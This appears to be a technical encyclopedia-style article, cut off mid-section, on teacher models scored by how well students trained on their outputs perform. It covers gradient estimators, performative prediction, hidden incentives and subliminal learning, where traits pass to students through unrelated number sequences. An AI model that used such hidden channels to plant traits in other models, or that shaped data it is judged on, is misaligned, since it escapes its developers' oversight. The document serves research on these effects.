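# Teacher models rewarded by the performance of students trained on their outputs

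## How a teacher can be scored on what its student learns

In machine learning, a teacher is a model that produces, labels, selects or explains training data for another model, called the student. Usually, engineers finish the teacher and freeze it before using it to generate the student's training data, so the student's performance has no effect on the teacher. A smaller family of methods, ranging from image simulators in 2018 to language models in 2026, tests the student after training and uses the result to change the teacher. That result is a student-based reward, a score for one model that depends on how well another performs.

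A model is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training uses a loss, a number that grows as the model does worse on an example. The gradient of the loss gives the rate at which the loss changes as each parameter rises, and each training step adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. If training uses a reward instead, each step adjusts the parameters in the direction that raises the reward. A language model assigns probabilities to possible texts, and training it on a text means raising the probability it gives to that text.

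### Two objectives

Distillation is the standard way for one model to teach another. The teacher produces outputs, and the student adjusts until its own probabilities match the teacher's. Write $\phi$ for the teacher's parameters, $\theta$ for the student's, $\pi_\phi$ for the teacher's probabilities and $p_\theta$ for the student's. Ordinary distillation solves

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\phi}\left[-\log p_\theta(y)\right],$$

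where $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over outputs $y$ drawn from the teacher. Only $\theta$ moves. The teacher's parameters appear in the formula as constants, and no term in it depends on whether the student ends up any good.

A student-based objective puts the teacher's parameters under the optimiser. Let $d$ be a lesson (one text, or a whole dataset), let $\theta^*(d)$ be the parameters a student ends with after training on $d$, and let $R$ be that student's score on questions held back from training. The teacher's problem is then

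$$\max_\phi \; J(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{d \sim \pi_\phi}\left[R(\theta^*(d))\right].$$

*Learning to Simulate* (Ruiz, Schulter and Chandraker, 2018) gives an early version of this as two nested problems. The inner problem trains the student on the teacher's data, and the outer problem trains the teacher on the result, with the inner problem as a constraint. Computing $R$ as written takes a full run of student training each time, so much of the engineering in this area goes into proxy rewards, which stand in for the trained student's performance and take less compute.

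Scoring a teacher on what its student learns is meant to address a mismatch that *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (2025) describes for reasoning models. Developers reward a model for solving problems, then use its worked solutions to train smaller models. The reward doesn't measure how well a student can learn from those solutions, and a model can be good at solving problems but middling at teaching.

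### Three routes from the score back to the teacher

The policy gradient is the most general route. Let the teacher produce lesson $d$ with probability $\pi_\phi(d)$, and shorten the score of the student trained on $d$ to $R(d)$. The objective is a weighted sum over all possible lessons, $J(\phi) = \sum_d \pi_\phi(d) R(d)$. Only the weights depend on the teacher's parameters, so

$$\nabla J = \sum_d R(d)\, \nabla \pi_\phi(d).$$

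Nobody can sum over every possible lesson. An average over sampled lessons would be manageable, and a fact about logarithms supplies one. Since $\nabla \log \pi_\phi(d) = \nabla \pi_\phi(d) / \pi_\phi(d)$, the term $\nabla \pi_\phi(d)$ equals $\pi_\phi(d)\, \nabla \log \pi_\phi(d)$, and the sum turns into an expectation:

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{d \sim \pi_\phi}\left[R(d)\, \nabla \log \pi_\phi(d)\right].$$

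The method samples a lesson from the teacher, trains a student on it, tests the student, and raises the lesson's probability in proportion to the score. It uses the score as a plain number and never differentiates it, so the student and everything else between the lesson and the test can be a black box. Ruiz and colleagues chose this method because their data came from an image-rendering engine that provides no derivatives.

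*Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019), a survey of such estimators, also derives the identity that makes them usable in practice. Probabilities sum to one whatever the parameters are, so

$$\mathbb{E}_{d \sim \pi_\phi}\left[\nabla \log \pi_\phi(d)\right] = \sum_d \nabla \pi_\phi(d) = \nabla 1 = 0.$$

Subtracting any constant $b$ from the reward therefore does not change the expected gradient. A good choice of this baseline, such as the running average of past rewards that Ruiz and colleagues used, removes much of the noise, because lessons that do worse than usual then lose probability instead of gaining slightly less. But the teacher learns only from lessons it produces, so a lesson with probability zero gets no credit, however well it would have worked.

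A more direct method, where it is available, is to differentiate through the student's training. One training step changes the student's parameters from $\theta$ to $\theta' = \theta - \eta\, g(\theta, \phi)$, where $\eta$ is a small step size, $\phi$ is the teacher's parameters, and $g$ is the gradient of the student's loss on the teacher's data. By the chain rule, the gradient of the student's later score $R$ with respect to $\phi$ is $-\eta\, \frac{\partial R}{\partial \theta'} \frac{\partial g}{\partial \phi}$, which is called a meta-gradient. It carries far more information than one number per lesson, since it indicates how each detail of the lesson should change. However, every step between the teacher's parameters and the student's score must be differentiable, and the computation has to keep track of every student step it covers. Text doesn't meet the first requirement because words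 are discrete, so the method is better suited to generators of images or soft labels. Generative Teaching Networks is the classic example.

Selecting among whole teachers requires no gradient. A developer trains several teachers, gives each its own student, and tests the students. The developer then replaces the teachers whose students did badly with copies of those whose students did well, makes small random changes, and repeats. Population-based training automates this kind of loop. The loop preserves whatever raised the students' scores, including habits that no teacher's own training rewarded. A research group that keeps the better of two teachers is running a slow version of this loop by hand.

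### Imitating one's own samples

The identity above also applies when a model trains on text it generated, with no filtering or alteration, so that teacher and student are the same network. The loss is $-\log p_\theta(y)$ on samples $y$ drawn from $p_\theta$, and its expected gradient, $-\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}[\nabla \log p_\theta(y)]$, is zero. On average, the model learns nothing from this text because it already matches its own output.

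Even when a model's expected change is zero, sampling noise can badly degrade it, because any finite batch over-represents some outputs and training shifts the model towards them. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (Xu, He and Cheng, 2025) treats repeated training on one's own output as a random walk. In the simplest case, each generation estimates the mean of a bell curve from $n$ samples drawn by the previous generation. The expected estimate stays constant, but its variance grows by $1/n$ every round. With 100 samples a round, the variance is 0.01 after the initial fit to real data and 0.5 by the fiftieth estimate. When the generations estimate the spread of the curve instead, the spread almost surely shrinks towards zero, even though its average over many repetitions stays constant. *A theoretical basis for model collapse in recursive training* (2025) reaches a similar result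 for a broader class of processes, in which average behaviour persists while sample quality degrades, and collapse follows without outside input.

Changing how the samples are drawn breaks the cancellation. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, sampled one answer to each of about 10,000 programming problems from a frozen copy of a language model, then fine-tuned the model on those answers. They removed only empty answers and one-line stubs, and never checked whether the programs worked. They sampled at an altered temperature, a setting that flattens or sharpens the model's probabilities, and cut off its least likely options. The 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model went from solving 42.4% of the problems in LiveCodeBench v6 to 55.3%, while adjusting only the original model's temperature got it to at most 43.5%. The procedure used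 no reward, so a student's improvement is poor evidence that anyone rewarded its teacher for it.

Filtering also breaks the cancellation. If the model trains only on samples that pass some test, the expected update becomes $\mathbb{E}[\mathbb{1}(y \text{ passes})\, \nabla \log p_\theta(y)]$, where the indicator is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. This is exactly the policy gradient with a reward of 1 or 0. Fine-tuning a teacher only on the lessons that helped a student therefore rewards it for the student's performance, even if the code never defines a reward.

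### Lesson A and lesson B

The difference between these arrangements is easy to compute for a teacher with one parameter. The teacher chooses between two lessons, and its parameter, the logit $z$, sets the probability of choosing lesson A, $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. When $z = 0$, both lessons are equally likely. The teacher's own work scores 1.0 on lesson A and 0.8 on lesson B, but the student learns more from B, reaching 0.70 compared with 0.50 after A.

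For any scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the expected score is $p\, r_A + (1-p)\, r_B$, and its derivative with respect to the logit is $p(1-p)(r_A - r_B)$. At $p = 0.5$, $p(1-p)$ is 0.25. Under the teacher's own score, the gradient is $0.25 \times (1.0 - 0.8) = +0.05$, so training moves the teacher towards always giving lesson A. Under the student's score, it is $0.25 \times (0.50 - 0.70) = -0.05$, so training moves the teacher towards always giving lesson B. If the teacher is frozen, the gradient is 0, and the student scores 0.50 or 0.70 depending on which lesson is sampled.

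| What updates the teacher | Expected gradient on the logit | Where it leads |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher's own score | +0.05 | Lesson A always; student at 0.50 |
| The student's score | −0.05 | Lesson B always; student at 0.70 |
| Imitation of its own unfiltered choices | 0 | Random drift |
| Nothing (frozen) | 0 | Half and half; student at 0.60 on average |

The same numbers can be used to work out the policy gradient update for a single sample. The derivative of the log-probability of the teacher's choice with respect to the logit is $1 - p = 0.5$ for A and $-p = -0.5$ for B. With the student's scores as reward, a draw of A gives an update of $0.5 \times 0.50 = +0.25$ and a draw of B gives $-0.5 \times 0.70 = -0.35$. The average is $-0.05$, so the update from a single draw of A has the wrong sign. Subtracting a baseline of 0.6, the average score, makes both updates exactly $-0.05$, though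 updates in real problems won't match exactly.

Selecting between teachers gives the same result without changing the logit. Suppose one frozen teacher always gives A and another always gives B. If we copy whichever has the better student, we copy the B teacher, without computing a gradient for either.

The better performer is probably often the better teacher, but *Train4Merge* (2026) reports the reverse in real models. The paper compares teachers trained by reinforcement learning (training on a reward) to teachers trained by supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers), and distils each into a student. On Geo3K, a geometry benchmark, the reinforcement-learned teacher scored 84.19% and the fine-tuned teacher 88.52%, but their students scored 91.51% and 90.68% respectively. On perception tasks, the teachers averaged 67.71% and 68.24%, in the same order, and their students 71.22% and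 70.36%. The students differ by less than a point in both cases, so these results are weak evidence for any general rule about which kind of teacher is better. They do show that ranking teachers by their own scores can put them in the wrong order. None of these teachers was rewarded for its student's performance, and the researchers found the reversal only by training the students.

### When a model's data depend on the model

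The lesson example has a relative in a literature that has nothing to do with teachers. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, studied models whose predictions change what they predict. A bank that forecasts a high risk of default charges a higher interest rate, and the higher rate makes default likelier. Let $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ be the distribution of data that follows from deploying a model with parameters $\theta$, and $\ell(z;\theta)$ its loss on a data point $z$. They define the performative risk as the loss a model suffers on the data it brings about:

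$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\left[\ell(z;\theta)\right].$$

The parameters appear twice, in the loss and in the data, and so the gradient has two parts. Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021), in *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model*, separate them explicitly. With $q_\theta$ for the probability density of $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$,

$$\nabla \mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\left[\nabla \ell(z;\theta)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\left[\ell(z;\theta)\, \nabla \log q_\theta(z)\right].$$

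The direct term gives the change in loss with the data held fixed. The data-influence term gives the change in loss caused by the data changing, and it has the same form as the policy gradient, with a loss in place of the reward. A learner that repeatedly collects data, treats them as fixed and takes a gradient step follows only the direct term.

A coin-flip example from Perdomo and colleagues shows how much that omission matters. A feature $X$ is either $+1$ or $-1$, and the coin lands heads with probability $\frac{1}{2} + \mu X + \varepsilon\theta X$. The model forecasts $\frac{1}{2} + \theta X$ and is scored by squared error, and $\varepsilon$ measures how much the forecast shifts the coin's odds. Repeated retraining settles at $\theta = \mu/(1-\varepsilon)$, which they call performatively stable, but performative risk is lowest at $\theta = \mu/(1-2\varepsilon)$.

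With $\mu = 0.2$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, retraining converges to a forecast of about 0.222, which matches the coin's actual lean. The forecast with the lowest expected loss is 0.25, although the coin then leans by only 0.225. It beats the accurate forecast (an expected loss of 0.2000 against 0.2006) because overstating the lean makes the coin more lopsided and easier to predict. At the stable point, the direct term of the gradient is zero and the data-influence term is about $-0.044$, so a learner with access to the data-influence term would move away from the accurate forecast.

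The gain in this case is tiny, and Perdomo and colleagues prove that the stable and optimal points lie close together when the loss is well behaved and the data respond only weakly to the model. Otherwise they can be far apart. Izzo and colleagues give a one-parameter problem in which repeated gradient steps, if they converge, end at exactly twice the optimum. In *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) survey the field since 2020 and report the same pattern throughout, with retraining easily reaching stable points while finding the optimum usually takes some knowledge of how the data respond to the model.

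The gradient of an expected score can have a direct term, from parameters that appear in the score itself, and an influence term, from parameters that change which data are sampled. In the student-based objective $J(\phi)$, the teacher's parameters only affect which lessons the student receives, so the direct term is zero and the whole gradient is influence. Supervised training on a fixed dataset has only a direct term. *Loaded DiCE* (2019), a paper on gradient estimators, gives the general two-term identity and notes when either term can be dropped. Dropping a term that equals zero doesn't change the gradient, but dropping a nonzero influence term changes what the learner can optimise, which the person writing the code may not realise.

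Self-imitation shows how much that decision can matter. Its direct term is zero, as shown above. The model's loss on its own samples, $\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}[-\log p_\theta(y)]$, is the entropy of its output, a measure of how varied that output is. The data-influence term is the gradient of that entropy. A model that followed it would learn to write text that it can easily predict, and the quickest way to do that is to write the same thing every time. In the lesson example with $p = 0.6$, this term would push the logit towards A at a rate of about 0.097, only because A is already the more common choice. Standard fine-tuning treats the samples as fixed, so it leaves this term out.

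### Conditions for registering influence

A gradient captures the teacher's influence on the student when the changes that the teacher's output causes in the student also change the teacher's update.

- The score comes after the output has affected the student. If a developer measures how well a lesson fits the student as it stands and then trains the student, the score cannot contain anything the lesson did. Many proxy rewards have this form, and they reward a guess about influence.
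- A path carries the score back to the teacher. The path may be a policy gradient, a meta-gradient or selection among teachers. A student's exam results that nobody uses to change or choose a teacher leave the teacher exactly where ordinary distillation does.
- No stop-gradient cuts that path. A stop-gradient is an instruction to treat some quantity as a constant, so that no update flows through it.

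The effect of a stop-gradient depends on how the student's score influences the teacher. A policy gradient treats the reward as a constant that multiplies $\nabla \log \pi_\phi(d)$, so a stop-gradient on the reward changes nothing. In a meta-gradient, the score influences the teacher through the student's updated parameters, so a stop-gradient on those parameters sets the teacher's gradient to zero. Finding a stop-gradient in the code is therefore not enough to tell whether the score influences the teacher.

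In *Sherpa* (2026), a teacher model tutors a student model through a dialogue about a problem, and the student then attempts a complete solution. The training procedure tests the student repeatedly with and without the dialogue in its input, and updates the teacher's policy using a reward for the improvement. This differs slightly from the standard pattern because the student's parameters stay the same, so the tutoring affects the student only while the dialogue remains in its input. The reward also includes penalties for bad formatting and repetition, which depend only on the teacher's text.

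### Present, revealed, pursued

Saying that a teacher "has an incentive" to do something can mean several different things. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) distinguishes them for learners that can alter their own future data. Its main example is a recommender system scored on how well it predicts clicks, which can raise its score by predicting better or by making its users more predictable. The paper calls an incentive for a behaviour present to the extent that the behaviour would improve performance, and absent otherwise. The incentive is revealed to a learner if, given enough capacity and training, the learner would come to perform the behaviour more often than chance, and hidden otherwise. The learner pursues the incentive if it performs the behaviour, and eschews it if not.

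If the developers of the two-lesson teacher care about the student's final score, the incentive to give lesson B is present under every arrangement in the table, since B always produces the better student. It stays hidden from the frozen teacher, the teacher that imitates itself, and the teacher trained on its own score, but the policy gradient on the student's score reveals it. Even then, the teacher may not pursue it for a long time. If training starts with $p = 0.9999$, the teacher almost never tries lesson B, the factor $p(1-p)$ is about 0.0001, and the gradient is around $-0.00002$. A developer watching for a few hundred steps would see the teacher give lesson A every time and might conclude that no incentive existed.

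Krueger and colleagues caution, however, that hiding an incentive does not prevent the behaviour. The frozen teacher gives lesson B half the time, for reasons unrelated to the student. A teacher with no student-based reward can still change its students a great deal, in ways nobody chose.

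## Ordinary distillation and subliminal learning: influence without a reward for it

Distilling one language model into another usually takes four steps. The teacher writes text, a filter removes some of it, the student trains on the rest, and a test measures the result. Only the training step changes any parameters, and those are the student's.

| Step | What happens | Parameters that receive a gradient |
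|---|---|---|
| Generation | The teacher samples answers to a list of prompts | None |
| Filtering | A rule discards malformed, wrong or off-limits answers | None |
| Student training | The student raises the probability of the surviving text | The student's, from its own loss on that text |
| Testing | The student answers questions held back from training | None |

The filter alters what the student reads without altering the teacher, because nobody trains the teacher on the answers that survived.

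On-policy distillation involves the teacher in every training step. The student writes the text, and the frozen teacher supplies its probability for every possible next word at each position. The student then shifts its own probabilities towards the teacher's. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) uses this method alongside ordinary distillation. The teacher responds to whatever the student has just written, but its weights stay fixed, so the way it responds does not change during training.

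### A preference carried by numbers

A frozen teacher can pass on more than the developer meant to teach. Cloud, Le and colleagues described a case of this in 2025, which they called subliminal learning, and published it in *Nature* in 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. A teacher that preferred a particular animal wrote sequences of numbers, and a student trained on those numbers came to prefer the same animal.

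Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the procedure with open models. They gave the teacher a system prompt (instructions placed ahead of the conversation) saying that it loved, for instance, wolves. They then asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers, and kept only answers made up of three-digit numbers and separators. The student, a fresh copy of the same model, trained on 10,000 of these answers without the wolf prompt. They then asked the student 50 questions like "what is your favourite animal?", 100 times each, and counted the answers that mentioned wolves.

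Before training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training on the numbers, the figure reached 50.4%.

Fine-tuning on any numbers could shift a model's favourite animal, so these experiments need a control student. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained one on numbers from a teacher with a neutral prompt. They compared the average change that the wolf-style prompt made to the teacher's internal activations with the change that fine-tuning made to the student's. The two changes grew steadily more aligned over training for students of a teacher with a preference, while for control students the cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones) stayed around 0.1. Removing the direction of the prompt's change from the teacher's activations while it wrote the numbers eliminated nearly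 all of the effect on the student.

Tang and colleagues trained their control students on numbers from the unmodified starting model, with identical training settings, and counted only the amount by which the treated student exceeded its control. To find out what in the numbers carries the preference, they recorded how often the teacher used each number at the start of its answers, then filled new sequences with random draws at those frequencies. This destroyed any pattern linking one number to the next. In three versions of Pythia-160M, an open model with 160 million parameters, the scrambled sequences kept between 40% and 92% of the transfer. In four OLMo models with a billion parameters, they kept only 5% to 36%. In earlier work with GPT-4.1 nano, Cloud and colleagues shuffled a teacher's numbers across its answers, and transfer fell sharply. What carries the preference seems to vary between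 models, so a filter built for one kind of signal may miss another.

The effect is also fragile, though researchers disagree about how fragile. Nief and colleagues trained their students with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on whose size is set by its rank. For the wolf preference, the effect peaked at rank 32, dropped to 22.0% at rank 256, and disappeared when they trained all the weights. The student's preference also depended on the system prompt used in training. When they removed that prompt at test time, the best student dropped from 50.4% to 12.9%. Blank and colleagues also found the effect only with low-rank training, and only with optimisers that rescale each parameter's step.

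Tang and colleagues contradict both findings, at least for Pythia-160M. In that model, the preference transferred under full fine-tuning with plain gradient descent once the learning rate was high enough. The difference in models may explain the disagreement, since the two earlier teams mostly used chat models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. LoRA is therefore not always required, but full fine-tuning may still suppress the effect in models closer to those that developers distil in practice.

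### Why a shared starting model matters

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains why unrelated data can pass a trait from teacher to student when both start from the same model. For squared error, the proof takes a few lines and uses the same approximations as *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026).

Suppose the teacher and student both start at parameters $\theta_0$. The teacher takes one small gradient step on a loss $L$ that instils the trait, which changes its parameters by $\delta = -\epsilon \nabla L(\theta_0)$. For any input $x$, related to the trait or not, let $h(x;\theta)$ be the model's output and $J$ the matrix of derivatives of $h(x;\theta)$ with respect to $\theta$ at $\theta_0$. To first order, the step changes the teacher's output on $x$ by $J\delta$.

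The student, still at $\theta_0$, takes one step of size $\eta$ to reduce the squared error $\frac{1}{2}\lVert h(x;\theta) - h(x;\theta_0+\delta)\rVert^2$. The gradient of this error is $-J^\top J\delta$, so the student moves by

$$\Delta\theta = \eta\, J^\top J\, \delta.$$

The overlap between the student's move and the teacher's is

$$\delta^\top \Delta\theta = \eta\, \lVert J\delta \rVert^2 \ge 0,$$

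and the student's loss on the trait, which it never trained on, changes by

$$\nabla L(\theta_0)^\top \Delta\theta = -\frac{\eta}{\epsilon}\, \lVert J\delta \rVert^2 \le 0.$$

Imitating the teacher on any input $x$ moves the student in the teacher's direction or, at worst, perpendicular to it. The trait loss falls unless the teacher's step left the teacher's output on $x$ unchanged.

A model with two parameters, $a$ and $b$, illustrates this. Its output on number prompts is $a$, its liking for owls is $a + b$, and both parameters start at zero. Training the teacher to like owls raises both parameters equally, say to 0.1, so its liking for owls becomes 0.2 and its number output becomes 0.1. A student starts at zero and trains only to match the number output. It ends with $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0$, so its liking for owls is 0.1, half the teacher's. If the student were a different model, whose liking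 for owls was $b - a$, training on the same numbers would leave it with a liking of $-0.1$. Matching the numbers passes on the teacher's liking for owls only if the student's parameters connect the two outputs in the same way as the teacher's.

The theorem covers one small step, but real students take thousands, and their parameters drift away from the shared starting point. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tests whether the alignment persists over many steps. Its networks classify handwritten digits and have three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher trained on the digits. The student started from the same initial weights as the teacher and trained only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. It then classified real digits with an average accuracy of 55.3% over 100 runs,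 compared with about 10% for guessing.

The student's training gradient pointed slightly towards better digit recognition on 78% of steps, but the average cosine similarity was only 0.0075, which is almost perpendicular. Subtracting the part of each update that would have improved digit recognition reduced accuracy to 10.1%, while the student matched the extra outputs as well as before. A milder intervention, which held the student close to its starting outputs early in training, only lowered accuracy to 49.0%. The subtraction experiment is strong evidence that a tiny, persistent alignment causes the transfer in this network. However, a developer worried about unknown traits couldn't use this method, because it requires knowing the trait in advance.

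A shared start is sufficient in the theorem, and Cloud and colleagues' failure to find transfer between independently initialised models suggested that it might be necessary too. Tang and colleagues found otherwise. They trained many students under different settings and counted those whose preference exceeded that of every control student. In the Pythia models, the counts fell steeply as teacher and student had less in common:

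| What teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| The same trained model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Initial random weights, but not the order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of pretraining data, but not initial weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Chance alone would rarely produce the counts in any row, so some transfer happens without a shared start. However, a median gain of 0.8 points is much smaller than 35.3, and the largest gains between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability. By contrast, with on-policy distillation every student gained some preference relative to its control, and the pairs that shared a model had no consistent advantage. In this method the student trains directly on the teacher's probabilities,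 including those for animal words, and deleting the animal words from the loss cut the transfer drastically.

### Having influence and being trained to use it

In the two-parameter example, the student's final liking for owls equals the teacher's $a$, so its derivative with respect to the teacher's parameters is 1 for $a$ and 0 for $b$. The pipeline never computes this derivative, so it doesn't affect the teacher's update.

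Suppose someone did compute it, and rewarded the teacher for how much its student liked owls. The teacher's update would then raise $a$ and leave $b$ unchanged. Training the teacher itself to like owls raises both by the same amount, so half of the change does nothing to the student's preference. The two teachers would therefore end up with different parameters and write different numbers, even though both would pass on the preference.

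In real models too, the strength of a teacher's preference does not determine how much of it the student acquires. Tang and colleagues gave some teachers a preference by training them on synthetic documents that stated it. Writing those statements in the first person rather than the third strengthened the teacher's preference but reduced what its student acquired. Moving the statements from the end of each document to the start left the teacher about as biased but also reduced the transfer. Nief and colleagues raised the best wolf figure from 50.4% to 75.8% by replacing the name "Qwen" with "Claude" in the system prompt used in the student's training data. Ordinary pipelines do not search for such settings, so the transfer that occurs is a by-product of the teacher's habits. The published results are therefore weak evidence of how much a teacher could transfer if it were rewarded for doing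 so.

In Krueger and colleagues' terms, ordinary distillation leaves any incentive to shape the student hidden from the teacher. Subliminal learning is a side effect of imitation, so finding it in a student is evidence about the teacher's traits but not about whether the teacher's training rewarded passing them on.

### A better teacher that nobody trained to teach

Ordinary distillation can also transmit something useful without a reward for it. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Model Can Help Itself*, improved a language model by training it on its own answers to maths questions, without checking whether the answers were right. In each round of their method, self-evolving post-training (SePT), the model writes one answer per question at a reduced temperature, trains on the answers at the normal temperature, and then writes the next round's answers with its updated weights. The model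 can learn from its own output because the two temperatures differ.

They then asked whether the improved model had become a better teacher. After 300 rounds they froze it and used 38,400 of its answers, unfiltered, to train a student that started from the original model's weights. A comparison student received the same questions in the same order and the same number of training steps, but its answers came from the original model. On MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, the improved model's student solved 64.9% on a single attempt, against 40.7% for the comparison student. The improved model itself scored 65.0%, so training on its answers alone gave the student almost all of the improvement.

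The generator's loss is the negative log-probability of its own samples and does not include any student's score. Each round's data affect the model that generates the next round's data, but every update treats the samples as fixed and so omits the data-influence term.

Temperature explains part of the advantage. In the experiment above, both generators sampled on a schedule that began at 0.6 and rose to about 0.79. Li, Zhao and colleagues also had both generators sample at 0.3, the setting that had worked best when the original model answered questions itself. The comparison student rose to 50.2% and the improved generator's student rose to 67.1%, narrowing the gap from 24.3 points to 17.0, or by roughly 30%. The researchers caution that the two experiments differed in other details and are not a clean test of temperature, so the 30% is a rough figure.

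It does fit another of their results, that the original model scores 50.2% without any training when it answers at a temperature of 0.3. A student trained on the original model's low-temperature answers therefore seems to learn little beyond the effect of the lower temperature, while the improved generator adds another 17 points.

Those extra points probably come from better answers. In a sample of 1,024 questions, with both generators at 0.3, the improved one answered 49.4% correctly and the original 37.2%. The improved one also finished more often, with 3.3% of its answers hitting the length limit compared with 15.5% for the original. The comparison is observational, so it can't separate the individual causes. The advantage was also concentrated in the first attempt. Under the original schedule, the chance of solving a problem at least once in eight tries differed by only 1.2 points, which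 is within the margin of error.

Leaving out the 67 test questions that resembled training questions hardly changed the gap, which was 24.7 points on the rest. Models trained for correctness can still be poor teachers. Here the generator happened to get better at both answering and teaching, but nothing in its training would have corrected it if only its answers had improved.

### Data that follow the student

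In both cases so far, the teacher would write the same text for any student. Other pipelines use information about the student's state, so the teacher writes different data for students that struggle with different things.

Kessler, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models*, start by having the student answer a small set of seed questions. A rule fixed in advance scores each question by the student's response, and the 1,000 highest-scoring questions go to a larger teacher model, usually GPT-4o, as examples. The teacher writes similar new questions and answers them. The student restarts from its original weights, trains on all the synthetic data gathered so far, and answers the seed questions again for the next round.

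The simplest effective selection rule used the student's loss on its own answer, which is high when the student assigns low probability to what it just wrote. Other rules used a separate reward model, had the teacher grade the student's answer, or chose varied questions that the student was uncertain about. Across four maths and logic datasets, each with a different small model as student, this loop produced better students than a single batch of data generated in advance with the same budget. Selecting by the student's uncertainty worked at least as well as having the teacher judge, and often better, while using fewer resources. The teacher's new questions matched the examples in difficulty, so picking questions the student found hard produced new ones it also found hard.

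The loop prompts the teacher but does not update it. The score that guides the loop measures the student's performance before the student trains on the new data.

*AutoScaffold* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) goes further by giving the teacher feedback on its own hints. The teacher is a frozen language model that monitors the training log while a student trains by reinforcement learning. Every $K$ steps, it retrieves statistics, individual attempts and its own past decisions, diagnoses why the student is failing, and rewrites the hints in the student's prompts. Some hints give strategies for a whole class of tasks, and others help with a single hard task. The student takes the final test without any hints.

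Hints help because of how the student's reinforcement learning works. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) and similar methods, the student makes several attempts at the same task, and each attempt's reward counts only relative to the others. If every attempt fails, or every attempt succeeds, the update is zero. With $G$ attempts that each succeed with probability $p$, the chance of a mixed group is

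$$u(p) = 1 - (1-p)^G - p^G.$$

If a student solves a task 1% of the time, a group of eight attempts will include both successes and failures 7.7% of the time. A hint that raises the success rate to 50% increases this to 99.2%. A hint that reveals the answer would push the success rate $p$ towards 1, and the learning signal would vanish again.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues report that their method beat the same reinforcement learning without hints in all four areas they tried, with students tested unaided. Success rose by 7.2 points on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, and average accuracy on question answering with a search tool rose by 4.0 points. On maths the gain was at most 2.0 points. Before using a new strategy, the system compares it on held-out tasks with the current strategy and with no strategy, and the teacher uses the results to decide which edits to keep. Removing that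 check lowered ALFWorld success by 14.1 points, nearly twice the method's gain there.

### Whether such a loop creates the same incentive

One objection is that AutoScaffold's validation step selects on student performance, which makes calling the teacher "frozen" look like a technicality. AutoScaffold proposes hints, measures how the student does with them, and keeps only those that raise its score. If a misleading hint raised the score, the loop would keep it, just as a policy gradient would reinforce it.

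The objection is right that the loop optimises the hints for their effect on the student. Any property of a hint that raises the validation score is more likely to survive, whether or not the developers would approve of it. Even without a reward, a capable teacher may aim at the student's success because its instructions describe that goal. Someone reading the hints during a single run might be unable to tell this system from one with a rewarded teacher.

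The loop does not change the teacher's own tendency to produce one hint over another. The teacher in the two-lesson example gives lesson A or lesson B with equal probability. If a check tries both on the student and keeps the better one, the student always ends up with B. When the check is removed and a new student starts, the teacher gives A half the time again, because its logit is still 0. A teacher trained by policy gradient on the student's score would keep giving B. Developers can test for this difference in a real system by clearing its stored hints and decision log, then measuring whether the teacher's first proposals differ from those it made before the run.

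The validation score also measures less than the objection requires. The system tests a new strategy before the student has trained on it, so the score reflects how much the hint helps a student who can read it and can't include what the student will retain once the hint is gone. The teacher does see later results in the training log and can use them in its next decision. Its effect on learning can therefore influence what it does next, but only through the text in its context window and only until the run ends.

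Small changes would turn either system into one that trains its teacher on student results. One could fine-tune AutoScaffold's teacher on the hints that survived validation, or keep whichever of several teachers had the best students. The preference for whatever had worked would then carry over to every later student. Kessler and colleagues in effect selected their scoring rules this way by hand, when they compared the students that each rule produced and recommended the rule with the best results.

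## Learning to Teach and Learning to Simulate: reward from a finished student

Two 2018 papers trained teachers on their students' results. *Learning to Teach* (Fan, Tian and colleagues) trained a small network to choose which examples a student should learn from. *Learning to Simulate* (Ruiz and colleagues) trained a policy to adjust the settings of a simulator that produced a student's training images. The students were image and text classifiers, tiny by current standards. Both methods score the teacher after the student has trained, so the score reflects how the teacher's choices affected the student.

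### A teacher that keeps or drops examples

In Learning to Teach, labelled examples arrive in small random batches, and the teacher decides whether to keep or drop each example. The student updates its parameters only on kept examples, once it has collected a full batch of them.

The teacher decides whether to keep each example using a short list of numbers (25 in the image tasks). Some encode the example's label, and others describe the student's progress (batches seen so far, average training loss, best validation loss). The rest describe how the student handles the example: the probability it gives to each possible label, and the example's rank within its batch by loss and by margin, which is the probability of the right label minus that of the most likely wrong one. A three-layer network with only 325 parameters turns these numbers into a probability of keeping the example. Fan and colleagues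 initialised it so that it kept about 88% of examples at the start.

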